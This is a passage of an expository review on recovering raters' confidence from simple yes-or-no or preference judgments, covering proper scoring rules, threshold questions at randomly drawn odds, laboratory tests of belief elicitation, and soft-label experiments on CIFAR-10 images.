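# Recovering calibrated probabilities from raters who give only simple judgments

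## Beliefs, calibration and what a simple judgment leaves out

People who label data for AI systems, or who compare the systems' answers, mostly give simple judgments, such as a yes or no, a choice between two options, or a thumbs-up. Raters usually hold the belief behind a judgment with some degree of confidence, which the judgment doesn't record. If one rater is almost certain that a comment breaks a site's rules and another only leans that way, both tick "yes" and the data look the same. Researchers in statistics, psychology, economics and machine learning have proposed several ways to recover this confidence. Some methods use only the simple judgments and others change the question slightly, and their assumptions about the rater differ greatly.

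A belief here is the probability a person gives to a claim, whether or not they state it. A person is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out to be true. Checking this takes a long record of claims. Calibrated forecasts can still fail to distinguish one case from another. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, therefore measure discrimination separately. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't.

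It must also be clear what a probability refers to. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers read a language classifier's probabilities in two ways. A 70% probability that a comment is offensive may mean that the classifier is right in 70% of such cases, or that 70% of people would call this comment offensive. Researchers can check the first reading with many comments whose answers are known, and the second by polling people about the one comment. Matters of taste may have no known answer, so a belief that anyone can check must be about a specific event, such as "another rater would also prefer this answer".

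Human judgments influence language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions. Raters see a prompt with two or more candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, usually under the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the chance of choosing one answer over another is a logistic function of the difference between their hidden scores. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is now only one part of the work that follows initial training, and AI systems supply some of the comparisons. The mix of human and AI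 judgments behind the latest models is unknown.

This process records a near coin-toss and an obvious win in the same way. Developers would like to tell them apart, so that a reward model does not learn a strong preference from a rater who was almost indifferent, and so that a classifier can report 60% when that is the right probability. They have hard labels (a single category with no probability attached) and would prefer soft labels (a probability distribution over the possible categories).

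Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked 480 people to judge images of digits, some handwritten and some that a program had made by blending two digits. For each of the ten digits the raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and about six people judged each image. Gathering several judgments per image also corrects wrong labels, which may explain some of the accuracy gains that earlier studies credited to soft labels. Here the majority answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten images and about 33% of the blended ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained the same small networks on the new majority answers as hard labels and, separately, on the soft labels. The soft labels still improved accuracy somewhat, but their larger benefit was better calibration on the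 images that people disagreed about. The main measure of calibration was the distance between the network's probabilities and the human soft labels, so the result shows that the networks reproduced the raters' doubt, but not whether that doubt was warranted.

### Scoring a stated probability

Getting honest probabilities from raters requires a suitable way to score them. If a site pays each rater the probability they gave to the actual outcome, raters can gain by exaggerating. A rater who believes 70% and says 70% expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but saying 100% raises that to 0.70. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that using the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome removes the incentive to exaggerate.

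A proper scoring rule is a way to score a stated probability against the outcome so that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the problem to a paper by Brier in 1950, which looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The two best-known scores are both strictly proper. Write *x* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. As penalties, where lower is better (part of the literature flips the sign), they are:

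- Brier score: (*x* − *y*)²
- logarithmic score: −ln *x* if the claim is true, −ln(1 − *x*) if it is false

For a rater who believes 70%, the expected Brier penalty is 0.7(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*², which rearranges to 0.21 + (*x* − 0.7)². The second term vanishes only at *x* = 0.7. Working out both scores for several possible reports gives:

| Report, when the belief is 70% | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
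|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

Of all the reports from 50% upwards, 100% receives the largest penalty under either rule. The infinite penalty in the table also occurs with real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared agencies' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but their mean log penalty was infinite. A single forecast of 0% or 100% that proves wrong is enough to produce that result. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to treat such a slip as "an unforgivable sin", and his objection is reasonable for ordinary raters, who say "definitely" rather freely.

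A rater can also be honest without being careful, for example by reporting 50% for a text they haven't read. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) quotes a 1976 description of scoring rules as a way to encourage careful and honest assessments and to measure how good those assessments were. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) shows that the encouragement to be careful can be weak. Any proper scoring rule gives raters a reason to report the belief they have formed, but the gain from looking harder may be too small to justify the effort.

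Marking answers right or wrong is also a scoring rule, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A rater who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true expects the same penalty, 0.3, for every report above 50%. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives raters a reason to report which side of 50% their belief falls on but no reason to reveal anything more. Threshold questions, which ask whether a belief exceeds a given probability, move the dividing line from 50% to that probability.

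### What a yes leaves out

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and only when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If nine answers in ten are yes, the average falls to about 0.47 bits. By comparison, if the probability scale is divided into 20 bands of five points each and a rater's belief is equally likely to lie in any of them, naming the band carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. An honest yes only narrows the belief to the upper ten bands, leaving about 3.3 bits unreported. This calculation overstates what raters could report, because it assumes they can find the right band. Pavlovic and colleagues avoided asking for numbers partly because cognitive research finds that people are poorly calibrated when they have to produce them.

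Adding raters does not necessarily recover the information that simple judgments leave out. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives an example in which every rater is 51% sure that an image belongs to one class and 49% sure that it belongs to another. Each rater names the likelier class, so the labels are unanimous. Adding more raters with the same beliefs would only make that class look more certain.

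"Soft label" can mean either the vote share or the mean belief. With *M* raters, a class's vote share is the number of raters who named it divided by *M*, and its mean belief is the sum of the probabilities all raters privately give it divided by *M*. In the 51% example, the vote share is 100% and the mean belief is 51%. The two are guaranteed to agree only when every rater is fully certain, or when raters' answers vary in exact proportion to their beliefs.

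A vote share can be badly misleading, as three imaginary crowds of 100 raters show. Each crowd answers the same yes-or-no question and gives 70 yes votes (in one crowd the raters waver, so 70 is the expected number).

| Crowd | Beliefs in "yes" | How they answer | Yes votes | Mean belief | Same answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wavering | all 70% | yes 70% of the time | 70 | 70% | 58% |
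| (b) Lukewarm | 70 raters at 51%, 30 at 49% | the likelier side | 70 | 50.4% | 100% |
| (c) Polarised | 70 raters certain of yes, 30 certain of no | as they believe | 70 | 70% | 100% |

The votes alone cannot distinguish these crowds. The mean belief cannot either, because it is 70% both when everyone is 70% sure of yes and when 70 people are certain of yes and 30 are certain of no. The vote share also depends on how people turn their beliefs into answers. If the members of the wavering crowd kept their beliefs but always gave the answer they thought likelier, all 100 would vote yes. A single vote from each person does not show how they chose their answer.

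*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where annotators genuinely disagree, the distribution of their labels is itself the correct training target rather than an approximation to one. That seems right if the aim is to predict how people would label an item, and all three crowds give the same 70%. But as an estimate of how sure people are, 70% is almost 20 points off for the lukewarm crowd.

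The mean belief of 50.4% describes the raters, and turning it into a calibrated forecast of the truth requires knowing where their beliefs came from. Suppose the lukewarm raters each started from 50% and moved to 51% or 49% on a small piece of evidence independent of everyone else's. Forty more pieces point to yes than to no, and combining them all by Bayes' rule gives about 83%. If the raters had instead all looked at the same blurred photograph, the combined figure would stay near 50%.

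Asking the same people twice separates the wavering crowd from the other two, because only its members change their answers. Real raters often change theirs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two AI answers and later judged some of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every rater had a favoured side and chose it independently each time with the same probability, that probability would be about 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This randomness in repeated judgments of the same comparison is called choice noise. But asking twice cannot distinguish the lukewarm crowd from the polarised one, because members of both repeat their answers.

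### Confidence, preference strength and disagreement

"How strongly do raters feel about this?" can mean several things. One of them is confidence, which is how sure a rater is that their own answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, confidence follows directly from the rater's belief, so someone who gives the claim a 30% probability answers no with 70% confidence. The leading theory in psychology is that the confidence people report is the probability they assign to their answer being right. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* describes the results of behavioural tests as mixed.

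Preference strength is how much better a rater finds one option than the other, and it is separate from the rater's confidence about which is better. If two answers are identical except for a typing error in one, the rater is certain which is better but hardly cares. If two answers give different doses of a medicine and one dose is dangerous, the difference is enormous, but the rater may be only 60% sure which is better. Rating forms often combine strength and confidence in one scale. In *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's language models of that name, raters marked their chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The bottom grade includes both pairs that barely differ and pairs that the rater could not judge. Meta then labelled the answers in each pair as chosen and rejected, and used the grade only to set how far apart their scores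 should be.

A person's confidence, the randomness of their choices, and the value they can expect to get from choosing need not rise and fall together. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, knowing how two situations rank on any two of these measures does not determine how they rank on the third. Confidence and randomness depend on which option is better, whereas value depends on how much better it is, so a person can be right about many minor choices and wrong about the one that matters most. Confidence and expected value do coincide when the payoff depends only on picking the correct option, as in many perception experiments. Some labelling tasks, such as naming the digit in an image, resemble these experiments, but choosing the more helpful of two essays does not. In experiments reported in *An Empirical Test of the Role of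 Value Certainty in Decision Making* (Lee and Coricelli, 2020), confidence in a choice depended on how certain people were of each option's worth as well as on the gap between the two.

Choice noise hides preference strength in the same way. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that choice rates reveal only the gap between two options divided by the noise. With a logistic choice rule, a rater with a mild, steady preference (a gap of 1 and noise of 1) chooses the better option 73% of the time, and so does a rater with a strong, erratic one (a gap of 3 and noise of 3).

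Disagreement is a property of the group, not of any single rater. A polarised crowd can disagree widely though every rater is certain, and raters who are each 51% sure of the same answer don't disagree at all. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several raters compared each pair of AI answers. After setting aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples they read, they traced most of the splits to taste or unclear prompts. Answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of the cases, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. A developer who reads a 70–30 split as 70% confidence would mostly be mistaking differences in taste for doubt.

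All this assumes that the rater has an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. But survey researchers have long known that people also answer questions they have no view on, and that wording or order can change their answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the discarded answers may have come from people with real but wavering beliefs, but others probably had no belief behind them to recover.

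## Yes-or-no questions at randomly drawn odds

A rater can show whether their belief exceeds a given probability by choosing between two ways of winning the same prize. Suppose a panel of moderators will later decide whether a comment breaks a site's rules. The rater can either bet on a violation, which wins $20 if the panel finds one, or enter a lottery that pays $20 with probability *t*. If *p* is the rater's probability of a violation, the bet offers the better chance of winning when *p* is above *t*, and the lottery does when *p* is below *t*. Choosing the bet counts as a yes.

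If *t* is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, a rater with belief *p* says yes with probability exactly *p*, because that is the chance that *t* falls below *p*. A rater whose belief is 70%, for example, has a 70% chance of saying yes. If each rater gets a separate draw, the share who say yes is an unbiased estimate of their mean belief. Raters don't have to state a number, only judge whether their belief is above or below the offered odds.

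This method works even when majority voting fails because every rater is 51% sure of the same class and the labels are unanimous. If each rater is offered a bet on that class at randomly drawn odds, about 51 in 100 accept. The draw supplies the variation that the labels lacked. A precise estimate takes many raters, since the standard error with 100 is 5 percentage points, and distinguishing 51% from 50% with any confidence takes about 10,000. But even 20 raters are enough to show that the crowd is far from certain.

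### Why an honest answer pays

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published the original procedure in 1964 to measure what something is worth to a person. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, illustrates it with a cheeseburger. The experimenter asks whether you would rather have the cheeseburger or one cent, the cheeseburger or two cents, and so on up to $20, then picks one of the questions at random and gives you what you chose there. Lying on any question can only leave you with the option you like less. To measure a belief, the experimenter replaces the cheeseburger with "$20 if the event occurs" and the sums of money with a 1% chance of $20, a 2% chance, and so on. The percentage at which a person switches to the lottery is their belief. According to Healy, Grether first used the procedure for beliefs in 1981, several economists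 rediscovered it, and Karni analysed it formally in 2009. It now has several names, including the Karni mechanism and BDM, for Becker, DeGroot and Marschak.

To save time, most experimenters ask only for the switching point. Suppose a person with belief *p* reports a cut-off *r*. With probability *r* the drawn *t* falls below the cut-off, and the person holds the bet and wins with probability *p*. Otherwise they hold a lottery with a winning chance somewhere between *r* and 1, which adds (1 − *r*²)/2. The total chance of winning is

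*rp* + (1 − *r*²)/2.

The chance has slope *p* − *r* in *r*, so it is greatest at *r* = *p*. *Metacognition about the past and future* describes a psychology experiment that paid people this way for rating their confidence in their own answers, and derives the same curve on a scale of points won and lost.

Misreporting a belief slightly barely reduces the chance of winning. Reporting *r* instead of *p* reduces it by (*p* − *r*)²/2, so a person who believes 70% and says 80% loses half a percentage point, or an expected ten cents on a $20 prize.

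Both options carry the same prize so that the rater's attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, gives the example of a person who can either bet on an event for $100 or take a sure $75. Someone indifferent to risk should bet if they think the event is more than 75% likely, but a cautious person needs to be more confident than that, so the choice reflects both belief and caution. When the prize is the same, its value to the rater multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels.

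The method still assumes that raters never choose a plan that leaves them worse off whichever question comes up, and that they have no other interest in the outcome. The second condition fails if, say, the rater wrote the comment. It can also fail because people enjoy some bets more than others, and many like to bet on their own skill. If a rater would give up 5 points of winning chance for the pleasure of backing their own answer, they accept the bet at any odds up to 75% when their confidence is only 70%, and adding more raters with the same taste does not remove the error. A dislike of bets with unknown odds has the opposite effect. A partial remedy is to offer half the raters a bet that the claim is true and the other half a bet that it is false. If the taste adds *d* to the acceptance rate in both groups, they accept at rates of *p* + *d* and 1 − *p* + *d*, and subtracting one rate from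 the other removes *d*. This remedy fails if people like betting that they are right but dislike betting that they are wrong.

### Scoring rules as bundles of threshold questions

A theorem that Healy credits to Savage and Schervish shows that asking a yes-or-no question at randomly drawn odds is equivalent to using a Brier or logarithmic score.

Start with a single threshold *t* and ask how much winning chance a rater loses by making the wrong choice, once the truth is out. If the claim is true, the bet would have won for certain, so a rater who took the lottery missed out on 1 − *t*. If the claim is false, the bet wins nothing, so a rater who took it missed out on *t*. A person who states a probability *x* has in effect said yes at every threshold below *x* and no at every threshold above it. Adding up the losses over all thresholds with equal weight gives (1 − *x*)²/2 if the claim is true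 and *x*²/2 if it is false, which is exactly half the Brier score. Other weights give other familiar rules:

| Weight on threshold *t* | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| all on *t* = 50% | ½ if *x* is below 50% | ½ if *x* is above 50% | marking answers right or wrong |
| equal everywhere | (1 − *x*)²/2 | *x*²/2 | half the Brier score |
| 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) | −ln *x* | −ln(1 − *x*) | logarithmic score |

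Schervish showed that, under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of this kind. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight, so that any report other than the person's true belief lowers their expected score. Healy describes the theorem geometrically, using a curve that plots the best score a person can expect against their belief. A rule is proper exactly when this curve never bends downwards and the payments for each report lie on the tangent at that point. The weight on a threshold *t* is how sharply the curve bends there.

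Someone who states 70% under the Brier score answers all the threshold questions at once, and the score averages the results. A randomly drawn question takes one term from that average. Honesty is optimal for the same reason in both cases, but the drawn question reveals only one answer instead of all of them. Thresholds can't be drawn this way for the logarithmic score, because its weights near 0 and 100% add up to infinity. This is also why its penalties can be infinite.

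In practice, the two forms require different reasoning from the rater. An experimenter can pay a Brier score as a chance of winning a prize instead of as money, which economists call the binarized scoring rule. A rater who reports *x* then wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. To see that honesty is best, the rater must weight these two chances by their own belief and compare the totals across reports. With a list of simple choices, Healy notes, the rater only has to pick the better option in each row.

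### The price in raters

Suppose that everyone's belief is 70%. A single yes-or-no answer at random odds is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose also that the same people would state probabilities that scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, an assumed but not unreasonable figure. The variance of one stated probability is then 0.15² = 0.0225. This is about one-ninth of 0.21, so yes-or-no questions at random odds need about nine times as many raters for the same precision. The difference in total rater time depends on how long each kind of answer takes.

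The comparison favours stated probabilities because it assumes that their errors cancel. If people also overstate by 5 points on average, adding raters won't correct that bias, and beyond about 75 raters the yes-or-no answers become more accurate. Disagreement among raters also narrows the gap between the methods, and when a crowd is so polarised that everyone states 0 or 100%, the two have the same variance.

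A project can use the same questions with fewer raters by spreading the odds evenly over them and randomising only who gets which, because most of the variance comes from luck in the draw. With the same 15-point wobble in people's beliefs, this reduces the requirement from nine times as many raters to about four. Another option is to ask for the ordinary label first and then offer a bet on it at odds drawn between 50% and 100%, since nobody should be less than 50% sure of the likelier of two answers. A rater who accepts counts as 100% for their side and one who declines counts as 50%. The average is still unbiased, and at a belief of 70% the variance falls to 0.06, which requires just under three times as many raters. *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* describes a similar question, "no-loss gambling", which lets people choose between winning €10 if their answer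 is right and winning €10 on a coin toss. Its odds are fixed at 50%, so it shows only whether someone thinks they are doing better than chance.

Misunderstanding is a more serious problem than variance. Suppose a fifth of the raters in the 51% crowd ignore the odds and say yes because they think the claim is more likely true than false. The estimate rises from 51% to 61%. If that fifth answered at random instead, the estimate would barely change, but in a crowd that is 90% sure, it would fall to 82%. Ordinary noise in raters' choices also biases estimates near the ends of the scale. The errors mostly cancel for beliefs in the middle, but at 99% there is far more room to err downwards than upwards.

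### One person's belief, or a whole crowd's

Successive halving is the efficient approach for a single person. The first question uses 50%, the second uses 75% after a yes or 25% after a no, and each later question halves the remaining interval. Three answers narrow the belief to an interval 12.5 points wide, and five narrow it to about 3 points, if none of them is a mistake.

Paying for these answers can reward lying, because each answer determines which lottery is offered next. Suppose the rater believes 30% and the experimenter will pay for one of the first two questions, chosen at random. An honest rater takes the 50% lottery, then prefers the bet to a 25% lottery, for an average winning chance of 40%. A rater who lies on the first question gets the 30% bet but is then offered a 75% lottery, which raises the average to 52.5%. To remove this incentive, the experimenter secretly draws the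 threshold that counts for payment before asking anything, and treats each answer as a commitment, so that a yes at 50% is also a yes at every lower threshold. If the hidden threshold lies inside the final interval, the experimenter asks about it directly.

In a crowd, each person can answer once and the thresholds can vary between people. The share of yes answers at *t* then estimates the share of people whose belief is above *t*, and doing this at several thresholds traces the distribution of beliefs. The lukewarm and polarised crowds both give 70 yes votes out of 100 to the plain question, and the polarised crowd has the same mean belief as one in which everyone is 70% sure. Answers at several thresholds tell all three apart:

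| Crowd | Yes at 40% | Yes at 50% | Yes at 60% | Yes at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 70% sure | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Lukewarm (70 people at 51%, 30 at 49%) | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Polarised (70 certain of yes, 30 of no) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Asking raters about a 60% threshold distinguishes the lukewarm crowd from the polarised one, which asking the plain question twice could not do. With 25 raters per threshold, the standard error of each yes share is at most 10 points, small enough to detect differences this large. The area under the curve of yes shares plotted against the threshold is the mean belief. The curve cannot show which rater holds which belief, because each rater has answered only once.

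### Laboratory tests

Experimenters cannot see a true belief, so most tests give people a known probability and check whether they report it. Hao and Houser (2011), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, told 130 students that bag A held ten chips. Two were white for half the students, and three for the other half. Bag B held an unknown number of white chips between one and nine. Drawing a white chip paid $10 and a black one $1. In the "declarative" version of Karni's mechanism, students named the number of white chips in bag B at which they would switch to it. In the "clock" version, a screen counted up from one towards the hidden number, adding one every five seconds, and students could press a key at any time to switch.

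Only 47% of the declared numbers were right in the first round, even though the problem was about as easy as such problems get. With the clock, 64% of the recorded answers were right, but this excludes the 39% of students whose count ended before they pressed anything. The clock excludes careless answers more often than careful ones when true beliefs are low, as they were here. Hao and Houser's own formula implies that this selection alone would have raised accuracy from 47% to about 57%. The rest of the difference may reflect better decisions, although the overall comparison is statistically weak (p = 0.096). In a surprise second round, the two versions were about equally accurate, at 57% and 60%, so one round of practice improved the declared answers about as much as using the clock had.

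Holt and Smith (2016), in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, also found that presentation mattered. They asked people to update a probability after seeing evidence. A two-stage menu of choices between lotteries produced more correct answers and smaller errors than either a quadratic (Brier-type) rule or the usual BDM procedure. Errors in such a task combine poor reporting with poor reasoning about evidence. But even for the starting probability of 50%, which people only had to repeat, between 20% and 33% of reports were wrong, according to Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*.

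Danz and colleagues tested whether the incentives themselves caused errors. They told students the chance that a red urn had been picked, asked them to report it, and paid them by the binarized scoring rule. Each condition had about 60 students, and all were told that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. When students also saw the exact chances of winning attached to every report, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% when they did not. The extra errors leaned towards 50%, a shift that can look attractive. If the true chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. Overall, the chance of winning falls by one percentage point. Adding a calculator that worked out this overall chance reduced false reports to 32.5%, still well above the 21.7% among students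 who were not shown the exact chances.

BDM seems to have the same problem. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) reports that revealing BDM's incentives also increased false reports, because people misunderstood them. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports in practice.

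Healy disputes the finding. In an experiment with Kagel, pairs of students agreed on a report over chat, so any plan to game the payment should appear in their messages. Ten teams under the binarized rule played with the payoff calculator, compared with one team given the list of choices, but only one team under each method reported something other than a belief it had stated. On two easy questions, with true answers of 60% and 50%, between 85% and 97% of individual reports were exactly right under both methods. An online study of about 500 Americans also failed to reproduce the distortion. People typed a number in Healy's version and used a slider in that of Danz and colleagues, and the subjects and instructions also differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Neither side found that explaining the payoffs in detail makes people much more honest on easy questions.

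*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) has the conditions closest to paid labelling. Burdea and Woon recruited 470 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them for their beliefs using BDM, the binarized rule or a flat fee.

| | Flat fee | BDM | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities reported exactly | 59.5% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Average error, in points | 11.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
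| Questions about the payment answered correctly at first try | 72% | 47% | 73% |
| Rated difficulty of the instructions, out of 5 | 2.43 | 3.60 | 2.96 |
| Time for the whole study, in seconds | 703 | 880 | 907 |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. Skill with numbers mattered far more than payment. In the flat-fee group, people who scored low on a short test of probability were 43 percentage points less likely to report the right figure than similar people who scored high. The incentives did help people without a college degree. The binarized rule also cut reports of exactly 50% on factual questions by 8.5 points, and those who moved off 50% tended to move in the right direction. BDM had no clear effect there. A newer online comparison, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), found that both incentive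 schemes took more effort than simply asking and made reports less accurate, the binarized rule more so than BDM.

This is discouraging evidence about complicated payment schemes for labelling, but it bears less directly on a single yes-or-no choice, because almost all these people had to produce a number and trust that a hidden procedure would reward it. The nearest evidence on separate choices comes from an experiment by Brown and Healy, which Healy summarises. People did not answer truthfully when they saw a whole list of choices on one screen, but did when the choices appeared on separate screens in random order. Healy thinks separate screens are impractical in most experiments because each person would have to click through the entire list, but a labelling project with thousands of raters can give each rater a single choice from the list.

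### Prices in place of probabilities

Economists have used the same estimator in field surveys for decades to value things that have no market price. In this method, called contingent valuation, a respondent hears a price and says whether they would pay it. If the prices are randomly assigned, the share of yes answers at each price estimates the share of people who value the thing at more than that. *Spatial and temporal risk as drivers for adoption*, on cattle vaccination in Tanzania, points out that a yes-or-no question spares people the work of coming up with a price. Yes-or-no questions about beliefs have the same advantage, since people would otherwise have to come up with a probability.

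Many surveys add a follow-up question. In *Food safety certification in urban food markets*, Peruvian shoppers who accepted a randomly assigned price for meat from certified stalls then heard a higher one, and those who refused heard a lower one. These first two steps of successive halving place each person in one of four ranges instead of two. *Willingness to pay for hepatitis B vaccination in Selangor, Malaysia* used a single question. It accepts that a follow-up is statistically more efficient, but warns that the second answer may be inconsistent with the first and that the opening price can pull later answers towards it. The Tanzanian survey ran this risk because every household heard the same opening price for a given vaccine (2,000 shillings, or about 95 US cents, for the routine one). The first answers therefore gave only one point on the curve, and the rest depended on the follow-ups.

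An opening figure of 90% could likewise suggest to a rater that a claim is probably true. Telling raters that the odds are random should weaken this effect, and asking each rater only once avoids inconsistent second answers.

Valuation surveys also can't measure how much people would pay above the highest price offered. *WTP for a QALY and health states* asked people about a treatment that would add a year of healthy life, with starting prices from 0.2 million to 4.8 million yen (about $2,000 to $48,000). Suppose a tenth of respondents would pay even the highest of these. The average would be 4.5 million yen higher if the treatment were worth 50 million yen to them rather than 5 million, but answers at the offered prices can't distinguish the two cases. An analyst has to assume a shape for the missing part of the curve or cut it off, and the estimate then depends on the highest price in the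 survey. Beliefs are easier to measure in this respect because they can't exceed 100%.

### When nobody settles the claim

All the payment schemes require a known outcome. Healy says that the experimenter must be able to observe the event, and prove it to the participants, before the experiment ends, and suspects that there is otherwise no strict incentive for honesty. Many labelling questions never get an official answer, but a project can still settle a random sample of items, for instance by sending one in fifty to a panel of experts, and pay only on those. In theory, raters still do best by answering honestly, because they cannot tell which items will count and the others pay nothing either way, but in practice the incentive is weak when only one item in fifty counts.

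Raters can also bet on other people's answers. Hao and Houser suggest a version for surveys, in which a bag holds 100 balls and the number of red ones equals the number of people, out of 100, who accepted a certain offer. In a labelling project, the red balls could stand for raters who called a comment offensive. A rater who chooses to draw from that bag rather than one with 60 red balls shows that they expect more than 60% of the others to call the comment offensive. Researchers can check that belief, but it is about the other raters, not the comment. Schemes that score raters against one another extend the idea to cases with no known outcome.

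Without any payment, the question becomes "Is the chance that this comment breaks the rules higher than 80%?" If people answer honestly, the share of yes answers still estimates their mean belief, by the same arithmetic. But raters lose the incentive to be honest and, perhaps more importantly, the lottery that gave "80%" a concrete meaning. The flat-fee results suggest that the missing incentive matters little when raters have nothing to gain by lying. It is less certain that ordinary raters can judge whether their belief is above or below a bare percentage, since many of Burdea and Woon's participants struggled with simple probabilities.

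No published AI annotation project seems to have asked raters threshold questions at randomly drawn odds. A trial would be cheap, because many labelling projects already include items with known answers to check their raters. A project could use those items to pay out the bets, compare the share of yes answers with how often the claims were true, and find out how many raters ignored the odds.

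## Many quick labels or a few stated probabilities: the image-labelling experiments

Researchers have compared, on the same pictures, two ways of getting soft labels that are more familiar than questions at random odds. One is to ask many people for one quick label each and use the vote share, and the other is to ask a few people to state probabilities.

The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. They are only 32 pixels across, and each belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, deer, ship and truck. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected quick labels for the 10,000 pictures in the test set for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2,571 people each labelled 200 pictures by clicking one of the ten classes. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per picture.

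Collins and colleagues built CIFAR-10S because vote shares can hide doubt. If everyone is 51% sure of the same label, for example, the vote is unanimous. They showed 248 people 25 pictures each, which gave 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 pictures, or about six per picture. They chose 886 of the pictures because the CIFAR-10H votes on them were the most divided, and added clearer ones for variety. For each picture, people named the most probable label and its probability, could add a second label with its probability, and ticked any labels they considered definitely wrong. The researchers also asked them to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so a stated 70% could be a person's own belief, a forecast of other people's answers, or a mixture of the two.

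A rater who gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20% leaves 10% unassigned. Collins and colleagues tried spreading the leftover probability evenly over the other eight classes, and also over only those the rater had not ruled out. If only "ship" and "airplane" remained possible, each would get 5%. Some raters put 100% on one or two labels without ruling out all the others. The researchers assumed that these raters still thought the remaining labels possible, and moved about a tenth of the probability to them. They chose a tenth from seven candidate values by testing networks on held-out pictures. An answer of 100% can therefore become about 90% in the finished dataset, so the researchers added some of the doubt in the soft labels.

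The averaged answers of six people only loosely resemble the votes of 51. Entropy measures how evenly a label spreads its probability over the classes, and its correlation between the two datasets was 0.596. The average Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move to turn one label into the other, was small at 0.028. Individual answers were fairly steady. When a picture appeared twice in a session, about 7% of people changed their top label, and the others changed its probability by an average of 6%.

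### Networks trained on each set of labels

Collins and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on about 7,000 pictures, 900 of which had soft labels in place of the original hard ones. They tested the networks on 3,000 other pictures, using the CIFAR-10H votes as the standard. The log penalty in the table is the average logarithmic score a network would receive if each picture's true class were drawn from the votes (machine-learning papers call this cross-entropy). Calibration error compares a network's confidence in its top label with how often that label also got the most votes. Lower is better for both.

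| Labels used in training | Log penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| 10% for every class on the 900 pictures | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| Label smoothing | 1.37 | 0.175 |
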